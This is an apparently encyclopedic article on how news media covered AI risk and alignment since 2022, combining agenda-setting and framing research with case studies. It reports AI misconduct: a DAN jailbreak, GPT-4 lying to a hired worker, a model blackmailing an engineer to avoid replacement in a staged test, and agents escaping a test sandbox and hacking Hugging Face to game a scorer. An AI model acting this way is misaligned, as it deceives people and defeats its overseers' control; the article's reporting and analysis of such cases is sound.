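# Media Coverage of AI Risk and Its Effect on Attention to Alignment since 2022

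## AI risk, alignment and how news directs attention

Media coverage of AI risk is reporting and commentary by newspapers, broadcasters and websites on the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. There was little of it before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI news began to grow quickly. Within months, warnings that advanced AI could escape human control had moved from a few research institutes and online forums to front pages. Pollsters asked the public about these warnings, and legislators held hearings.

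The causal links between these developments are disputed. The coverage may have worried the public, and public worry may have moved governments, or all three may have been responses to the same rapid progress in AI. It is also unclear how much money and how many recruits the attention brought to research on keeping AI under control. Some critics say the coverage is alarmist and distracts from harm AI already does, while others say it came years late. Both criticisms assume that coverage has effects, an assumption that needs separate evidence.

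### The risks in question

Most of the recent stories are about large language models, AI systems that learn from text to produce text. ChatGPT and its rivals run on them.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the research on that problem. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) quotes a Financial Times article that gives a modest example. Alignment researchers helped train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to refuse questions about how to self-harm or how to get bigoted language past Twitter's filters. A version without that training answered both.

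AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI, and alignment is one part of it. Some safety work falls outside alignment, such as keeping a drug-discovery program away from people who would use it to design chemical weapons. The program would already be doing what its user wants, so making it more obedient to the user would not prevent the harm.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The standard illustration is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, a machine far more intelligent than people, whose only goal is to make paperclips, uses up the planet and everyone on it to make them. The machine does this without any ill will. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point to newspaper readers in 2017, saying that the real risk "isn't malice but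 competence".

Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as bias, fraud, privacy loss and job loss. For example, a swindler can use current AI, which is not superintelligent, to clone a daughter's voice and get money out of her parents.

The categories of existential risk and present harm overlap. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm causes present harm and also fails to do what its developers intended. When someone counts "existential risk stories" against "present harm stories", the totals depend on where they put such cases.

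### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the effect by which audiences come to regard the issues that the news covers most as the most important. It concerns attention rather than opinion. A newspaper may make its readers think about a policy without persuading them that it is right.

The classic test of how news directs attention comes from the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and interviewed 100 people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote. Interviewers asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers collected the nine newspapers, magazines and newscasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. They sorted the contents into 15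 categories and separated major items (on television, a story of 45 seconds or more, or one of the three lead stories) from minor ones. The correlation between the news's emphasis on issues and the voters' ranking of them was +0.967 for major items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

These correlations are surprisingly close to perfect and deserve some suspicion. They cover only a short list of campaign issues, such as foreign policy, law and order and civil rights, and describe the town as a whole rather than individual voters. Most later comparisons have also found correlations of +0.50 or higher, though seldom this high. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but they argued against two other explanations. The first was that voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events. They replied that voters had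 hardly any way to observe a national campaign except through the media. The second was that editors might have been giving readers what they already cared about. They replied that studies had found sharp differences between journalists and audiences on what counts as news, and that none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill.

The first reply is weaker for AI than it was for a presidential campaign. Hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot, and someone who sees it do part of their job may start to worry without having read about it. Nobody has first-hand experience of losing control of a superintelligent machine, so if the argument is right, news should affect concern about existential risk more than concern about jobs.

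Testing whether news coverage changes what people consider important requires altering the news and measuring the audience's response. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this with real broadcasts in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what looked like recordings of the previous evening's network news. For some groups, they spliced in old stories about the weakness of American defences. Over six days, defence rose from sixth to second in importance among eight national problems for viewers of the altered programmes, while its rank did not change for the other viewers. A follow-up experiment produced a similar rise for pollution, from fifth to second, and a smaller one for defence. Inflation did not rise, but viewers had already scored it 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment,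 which left little room for an increase.

The groups had only 13 to 15 members each, and the researchers randomized whole viewing sessions rather than individuals. They asked their final questions a day after the last broadcast, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. But outside events were the same for every group, so they can't explain the effect here, as they might have in the Chapel Hill study.

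More recent work supports the distinction between attention and opinion. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments with a major news outlet, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Editorial decisions had large effects on what readers knew but almost no effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. So more people having heard that AI might cause extinction is weak evidence that they have come to favour any particular law.

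### Framing

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) gave a definition that many scholars still use, that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Two newspapers can therefore give a story equal space but leave their readers with different ideas of what went wrong. According to Entman, frames define problems, identify causes, make moral judgements and recommend remedies, though the frame in a particular text need not do all four.

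Suppose a chatbot threatens a user. One reporter may treat the episode as a product defect, trace it to a hurried launch, blame the company and suggest more testing. A second may treat it as an early sign of lost control, point out that nobody has a reliable method of alignment, and suggest halting the training of larger models. A third may treat it as a joke. Every sentence in all three reports could be accurate, because the reports differ largely in what they leave out.

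Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered a choice between two programmes. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200, but by only 22 percent when it was described as letting 400 die. The result does not apply directly to AI news, because Kahneman and Tversky changed only the wording, while rival frames of AI risk usually differ in their factual claims as well. A reader who changes her mind after a story about extinction may be responding to an argument rather than to the wording.

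Content analysis is the systematic coding of many texts to count what they say. Coders often add up positive and negative statements and treat the balance as the message. Entman objects that a single prominent passage can outweigh many minor ones, and that readers may not take away the frame that is in the text. A count of alarming headlines therefore measures what outlets published but cannot show what readers concluded.

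### Policy windows

Governments, like readers, can attend to only a few things at once. The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials and legislators are actively working on at a given time. The most widely used account of how an issue joins it comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that compete for attention, proposals developed by specialists, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally a problem, a proposal and political will coincide for a short period, called a policy window. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time and money preparing to use it. Some are advocates and lobbyists who work in the open,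 and others are analysts or academics whom the public never hears of.

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) stresses that attention to a new problem can shift dramatically while policy stays the same, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve it. On this account, a wave of frightening stories supplies only one of three conditions for policy change. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that whether a shock creates an opportunity for policy change depends heavily on existing public interest, how clear the event's causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. The causes and harms of a future AI catastrophe are less clear, because the harm has not happened and experts disagree about the cause. AI risk has had stronger organised support, because institutes devoted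 to the subject existed for years before ChatGPT.

An issue can also reach the agenda without becoming law. Several scholars whom Signé reviews divide the process into an agenda window, which produces a commitment or a proposal, and a later decision window, when parties bargain and those with a veto can use it. A hearing on AI is evidence only that the agenda window has opened.

Kingdon's framework can fit almost any outcome in hindsight, which is a weakness when applying it to recent history. Researchers can attribute a bill's passage to an open policy window and its failure to streams that never met. DeLeo and colleagues report a complaint in the literature that researchers use Kingdon's terms but define them differently. The framework can be tested only if researchers can date the problem, the proposal and the political opening separately, using evidence other than the outcome.

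### From an event to a research field

Together, these ideas form a chain in which an event or warning produces coverage, coverage raises public concern, concern puts the issue on the policy agenda, and attention brings money and people to alignment work. Any step could fail while the others hold, and each can look causal when it is not, for different reasons.

The first step in the chain, from a warning to news coverage, is hard to isolate because AI companies release new models constantly. If a researcher resigns with a warning in the week of a big launch, the stories that follow may have more to do with the launch. The link is clearer when reporters say the warning prompted the story. Comparing similarly serious warnings that happened to appear on quiet and on crowded news days would provide better evidence.

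The best evidence on whether news coverage raises concern comes from randomized experiments. Many are survey experiments, which show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers, but participants read assigned texts rather than choosing their own as they would at home. To avoid this problem, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small US outlets and had groups of them publish articles on an agreed subject on randomly chosen dates. Over the treatment week, Twitter discussion of the broad policy area grew by 13,166 posts, about 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume. The experiment shows that even small outlets can increase national discussion of an issue. However, its subjects ranged from immigration to water and did not include AI, and posting about an issue is different from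 worrying about it.

Causation is harder to establish when governments are involved. Officials read the same news as voters, and lobbyists can reach them directly. Summits and hearings also make news, so government action may be causing the coverage. Showing that coverage rose first is useful but insufficient, since a new and more capable model could drive both. It would help to find a change in coverage that is unrelated to how serious the problem is. Eisensee and Strömberg used such changes in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, a study of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that US relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't affect how much help disaster victims need, so they conclude that news coverage drives relief decisions. Their result links coverage to government action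 but doesn't establish whether voters played any part.

Regulating a new technology is slower and less routine than approving flood relief under an existing programme, so it would be surprising if news coverage had as large an effect on it.

The last step, from attention to money and people, has the most obvious confounder, because nearly everything connected with AI grew in the same years as alignment research. To credit the news, one would have to show that alignment research grew faster than AI research in general, and that the change followed the coverage rather than a funder's earlier plans. Dated grant decisions and application numbers from before and after a burst of stories could help test this. Researchers' own accounts of why they joined could also help, though they may misremember their reasons.

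### AI risk in the news before 2022

Newspapers were publishing stories about AI and human extinction before ChatGPT appeared. For a University of Nottingham blog post in June 2023, Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". British newspapers had published about 200, the earliest in 2007. That averages roughly one a month across the national and regional press, even counting the surge in early 2023.

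Early news stories about AI risk came in bursts, usually prompted by someone famous. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to study AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. The same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

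The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risks, drafted the open letter of January 2015 and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. Hawking, Musk and many working AI researchers signed it. The letter was milder than its reputation. Its signatories emphasized the benefits of AI and called for research on how to make systems safe and keep them under control. A twelve-page list of research questions was attached. One signatory, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought one-sided reporting of AI's alleged risks was already giving the field a bad name. More than 1,000 scientists signed a second letter that summer, which made a narrower and more quotable demand for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The two letters are easy to confuse, but only the first was about the research now called AI safety and alignment.

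Nerlich found that interest in the English-language press grew from around 2017, as machine learning advanced and worries about the ethics of algorithms spread. Her search covered only articles containing the phrase "existential risk", so it cannot show how the press covered AI in general. A 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen used a broader sample of 760 British articles. According to Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Brennen was already arguing, four years before ChatGPT, that the press favoured sensational threats to the world over more urgent and realistic dangers, and relied on figureheads such as Musk. Right-leaning papers wrote more about economics and national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination, ethics and privacy.

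These stories rarely mentioned alignment itself, and the term was not widely known. Nerlich, who had just read sixteen years of them, wrote that before she started she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres. The Guardian did report in April 2020 that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord rated "unaligned AI" a likelier cause of existential catastrophe than climate change.

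## How chatbot behaviour and safety tests became news

Before 2022, a story about AI risk usually began with a famous person's opinion. In June 2022, a second kind of story appeared, which began with something a program had written. In these stories, someone identified by name and job title usually presents a startling transcript or test result, the company responds, and other outlets run shorter versions. Even a denial prolongs the coverage, because it gives reporters a second source and a reason to write again.

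### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began chatting with LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. In these chats LaMDA produced text about its rights and personhood, and Lemoine came to believe that it was a person. The Washington Post broke the story on 11 June 2022 in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). By then Google had reviewed and dismissed the claim and put Lemoine on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy. A Google spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it".

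Lemoine's evidence was *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), an interview with LaMDA that he had sent to Google executives that April. Its best-known passage describes being turned off as "exactly like death". A note in the published version explains that Lemoine and a colleague combined several chats and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies. In one edited prompt, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied that it was. Another reply listed time with friends and family among its pleasures. Lemoine himself pointed out that LaMDA often described doing things it had never done, such as being in a classroom. Anyone who read the whole document had good reason to doubt the passage about death.

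Tiku tried LaMDA herself and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It answered that it didn't. Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the answer she wanted. That explanation undermines his own evidence, because he had treated LaMDA as a person in all his questions.

The shorter versions of the story appeared within two days. Lemoine had told Tiku that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old child who happened to know physics. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) turned this into a claim that the chatbot thinks and feels like a human child, although it quoted his original sentence directly below. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) was more cautious in its text than in its headline, and gave Google's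 view that he was mistaken. Reporters were not especially credulous. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) opened by saying that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. But the headlines were too short to mention the leading questions, or the second conversation that had the opposite result.

Sentience is a separate question from alignment, because a conscious system could be obedient and a system with no inner life could do great damage. The transcript did illustrate that a chatbot may play along with whatever its user assumes, which is a more ordinary alignment problem. Critics quoted in ZDNet's *Sentient?* made a related point when they warned that bots which simulate consciousness are seductive, and that excitement about them distracts from the real problems of AI projects.

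### ChatGPT, cheating and jailbreaks

ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release on 30 November 2022, but Columbia Journalism Review, which tracked online and television stories, found that online coverage did not pick up much until January and February 2023. Around then, BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a related chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. The competition between companies seems to have been bigger news than the product. Six months after the launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much attention as cryptocurrencies had in 2021. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested that one reason was the tool's direct implications for journalists' own work.

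Many early stories were about cheating. Students handed in essays that ChatGPT had written, and in January 2023 New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks. Other stories were about "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it was trained to refuse. One of the best known, called DAN for "do anything now", told ChatGPT to play a chatbot with no rules.

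Stories about cheating and jailbreaks both described a technology out of control, but they relate to alignment differently. Cheating misuses a system that does what its user wants, whereas a jailbreak gets a system to do something its developer trained it not to do. OpenAI had spent months training ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, and a paragraph of role-play could get around that training. This failure was easy to overlook because the results people posted were often jokes.

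### Sydney

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours typing to Bing's new chatbot, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The Times published the transcript under the headline "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive.'"

Those words are in the transcript, but Roose had first explained the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", a hidden, darker part of the personality, and asked the chatbot about its own. The chatbot described what such a self would feel like if it had one. The headline left out that condition, much as retellings of Lemoine's remark had. Roose told readers that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that it was not sentient. Critics then simplified the coverage too. Columbia Journalism Review cited the Times story as an example of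 anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to non-human things, and described the paper as "claiming" that the chatbot wanted to be alive, although the paper had been quoting the chatbot.

Within days, on 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty a day, explaining that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. Google had denied that LaMDA needed fixing, whereas Microsoft's limits confirmed that Bing had a fault. They also made the alignment question clearer than the headline had. Microsoft had tested the chatbot before release but had not foreseen how it would behave in a long conversation, and its first remedy kept users away from that behaviour without fixing the cause.

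### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The next story came from OpenAI's own safety report, published when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The report described tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, to see whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

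Journalists reported in headlines that GPT-4 had hired a human and lied to him. The main omissions were the test's purpose and outcome. The testers had set out to measure whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and OpenAI reported that it had been ineffective at both. GPT-4 also could not browse the web, so a researcher operated the browser for it. OpenAI's short account did not mention this, so some of the context was already missing before journalists began writing.

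GPT-4's lie is harder to dismiss than LaMDA's answers, which Lemoine had asked for, because OpenAI's account contains no instruction to deceive the worker. GPT-4 made a false statement as a step towards a goal, and it wrote out the purpose in its reasoning. Alignment researchers had worried about this kind of behaviour, though the model was not yet capable of doing much with it.

### Staged blackmail

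Testers then began to build situations designed to bring out such behaviour. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published its safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Testers instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

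Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. Anthropic reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84 percent figure is therefore the blackmail rate when the model had only those two choices, and it can't be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. TechCrunch's headline was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", though the engineer and the affair were fictional. A year later, The Week's *Rogue AI*, a round-up of press comment, gave even less context. It included the statement that leading models have "attempted blackmail" to complete their tasks, but didn't mention that the tests were staged or name any model.

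A staged test can still be informative because it shows what a model will do under pressure before anyone finds out by accident. Its weakness as evidence was that, until 2026, readers could reply that nothing had actually happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and did not know whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software vulnerabilities, with the usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models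 escaped the isolated test environment and, in OpenAI's words, were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

The word "rogue" soon became common in news coverage, and reporters attributed it to OpenAI, although OpenAI's statement does not contain it. Examples include BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched ‘unprecedented’ cyber-attack* (2026), Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and the Associated Press's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) collected other examples of the coverage, including "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

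Critics repeated the misattribution. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel faulted the companies for blaming a model that "went rogue", and said that journalists on deadline repeat such framing. "Rogue" was the reporters' word, so his criticism of OpenAI was partly misplaced. But he had a point about OpenAI's statement, which describes how the models identified, exploited and inferred things during the break-in and hardly mentions the people who set up the test.

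Much more came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and three outside researchers published their own after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks and supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

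The two reports differ about the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, and its August report still described them as looking for answers online. This became the popular version of the story. Wijk and colleagues concluded that hundreds of agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already generate correct answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They were trying to get round that check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as the researchers could tell.

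This second account draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning, and it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. But the researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they said these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what the researchers published.

The reported numbers changed as the story spread. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents had used the message board. A week later, Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reported that all 1,200 agents had hacked Hugging Face, although about 500 of them had only used the board. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went much further and retold the incident as a narrative history, with "brave comrades" and three agent "civilizations" that rose and fell. Olson (2026), in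 *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that this distracted from the human failures at OpenAI.

However, some of the drama was in the evidence. One agent's reasoning on finding the message board begins "OH MY GOD!" These models learned to write from human text, so their output reads like human writing, and a reporter can give readers an impression of excitement or loyalty just by quoting it word for word.

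### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Many people who study computers or minds thought the coverage had misdescribed what happened. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue, because it had done what it was asked to do, although by cheating. An earlier report in the magazine had described the agent as running amok.

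Newport made the fullest case for this view in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, published within weeks of the break-in. A large language model only produces text. A separate program, called a harness, prompts it for a plan and then carries out the steps. Newport argued that anyone who gives this combination a hacking test without the usual safeguards should expect it to hack things and to produce some strange plans. Newport thought the real story was OpenAI's sloppiness, and cited a Financial Times report that the company had been warned about its methods and that its staff were unsurprised.

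Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, also argued that such language suits AI companies, because people hold them less responsible if the software seems to act for itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), blamed the humans who failed to make the testing conditions safe.

OpenAI's technical report strongly supports this complaint. On 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, and the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July an outage revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

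Sceptics simplified the story as well. According to the Los Angeles Times column, OpenAI disabled the safeguards to see what would happen without them. OpenAI said it did this to measure what the models could do, and it had intended the test environment to contain them. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that OpenAI was using its danger to advertise its power. OpenAI may well have benefited from this, but Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and reported it to the police before anyone there knew that OpenAI was involved.

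Defenders of the word "rogue" reply that it need not imply malice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. In an early report in the same magazine, the Oxford engineer Philip Torr called the episode an example of misspecified goals. On this view, "it was only following its task" describes the problem, as it would for Bostrom's paperclip machine.

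There is also evidence that the agents did not simply follow instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway. OpenAI itself classed the behaviour as misaligned. Ahmed describes another case from that summer, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute reported that this deception had appeared "without specific prompting".

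*OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, an Obsolete article also published in TIME, argued that the specifics of the Hugging Face case "won't change the upshot". That is right about the harm, which is the same whatever went on inside the software that stole a credential, but less convincing about the remedy. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, which suggests that much of the danger lay in the test set-up. It also found that probing beyond the permitted limits had increased during training, where successful cheating sometimes earned a reward. A better-sealed test environment would not have changed what the models had learned in training.

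## Public warnings by researchers: letters, statements and resignations

Some stories about AI risk begin when a researcher decides to warn the public. By May 2023 there were many such warnings. The Associated Press remarked in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime, taken up by Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old statesman Henry Kissinger. But it added that the concerns of insiders in AI research were attracting particular attention.

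Insiders have an advantage as sources because they may have seen systems that their company has not released. They also seem to speak against their own interest, since their pay and shares depend on the technology, although a company may gain from the impression that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. A reporter can't check a forecast of human extinction but can easily check that someone worked at Google, resigned, and gave up money to do so. Coverage of a warning therefore tends to focus on the person who gave it.

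Everyone who signs a letter has to accept the same text, even when there are thousands of signatories, whereas someone who resigns can say whatever they like but speaks only for themselves.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

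The letter covers more kinds of harm than it is known for. Four questions near the start concern propaganda, job losses, machines that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. The letter also includes proposals for watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

The New York Times and the Guardian led their headlines with Musk, the most famous signatory, though he had not written the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote it in consultation with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. Reporters with a long list of names usually pick the one readers know, and much of the argument that followed was about Musk's motives.

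The list of signatures caused a second problem, because some of the early names were false and reporters could check them. The number of signatures, which eventually reached 31,810, had helped to make the letter news. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two false names, those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people had maliciously added names before the institute had a working system for checking them.

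The most damaging complaints came from researchers the letter cited. Its opening sentence, which says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, cites twelve works in a footnote. Within days, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were unhappy with how the letter had used their work. Three of them, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, had helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that language models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation meant only that the cited researchers endorsed that one sentence. This defence fails for *Stochastic Parrots*, because Gebru, Bender and Mitchell reject the claim that AI has anything like human-competitive intelligence.

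The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had a different objection. She argued in her research that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. She accepted that AI might contribute to a catastrophe, but told Reuters that it did not need human-level intelligence to do so.

Critics also attacked the demand itself. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers regard the total computation used in training as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That was workable, but the letter had not specified a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that an early version had wrongly stated that OpenAI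 was training GPT-5.

No major laboratory announced a pause, but the letter affected the debate by turning a general unease into a question. Reporters could now ask any company or politician whether they would stop.

### Yudkowsky in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written about the dangers of AI for two decades. He did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. The next day TIME published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

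He argued that researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He wrote that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from the failure and try again, as people do in most fields. He therefore considered a six-month pause useless. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone could use for training, and a record of every specialised chip sold.

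Most of the attention went to Yudkowsky's statement that if a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom already knew his views, disagreed about what he meant. Some thought he had merely been frank about what enforcing any serious treaty involves, and pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a war. Others replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, and that a treaty does not normally permit attacks on states that never signed it. This last objection is hard to answer, because Yudkowsky had written explicitly about countries outside the agreement.

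The article reached the White House within a day. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that a reporter first asked about the pause letter, which he attributed to a thousand of the world's smartest people, and received a serious but uninformative answer. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy," the reporter said. "But is it?" He left out Yudkowsky's qualification that this was the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions.

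The article may have had some effect despite the laughter. Some forum readers feared that it would make the whole field lose credibility. One of them showed it to four friends who did not work on AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought caution made sense if experts took the possibility seriously. The second agreed that safeguards were needed but called the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to generalize from, but their reactions suggest that a reader can reject a warning's tone and still accept part of its content. An extreme demand may also make a six-month pause look moderate. The order of the questions at the White House fits that idea but can't confirm it.

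### Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton's work on neural networks underlies most current AI, and he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun. He said that companies should not scale up AI systems until they understood whether they could control them. The pause letter had demanded something similar, but this warning came from one person with undisputed expertise who was giving up his job.

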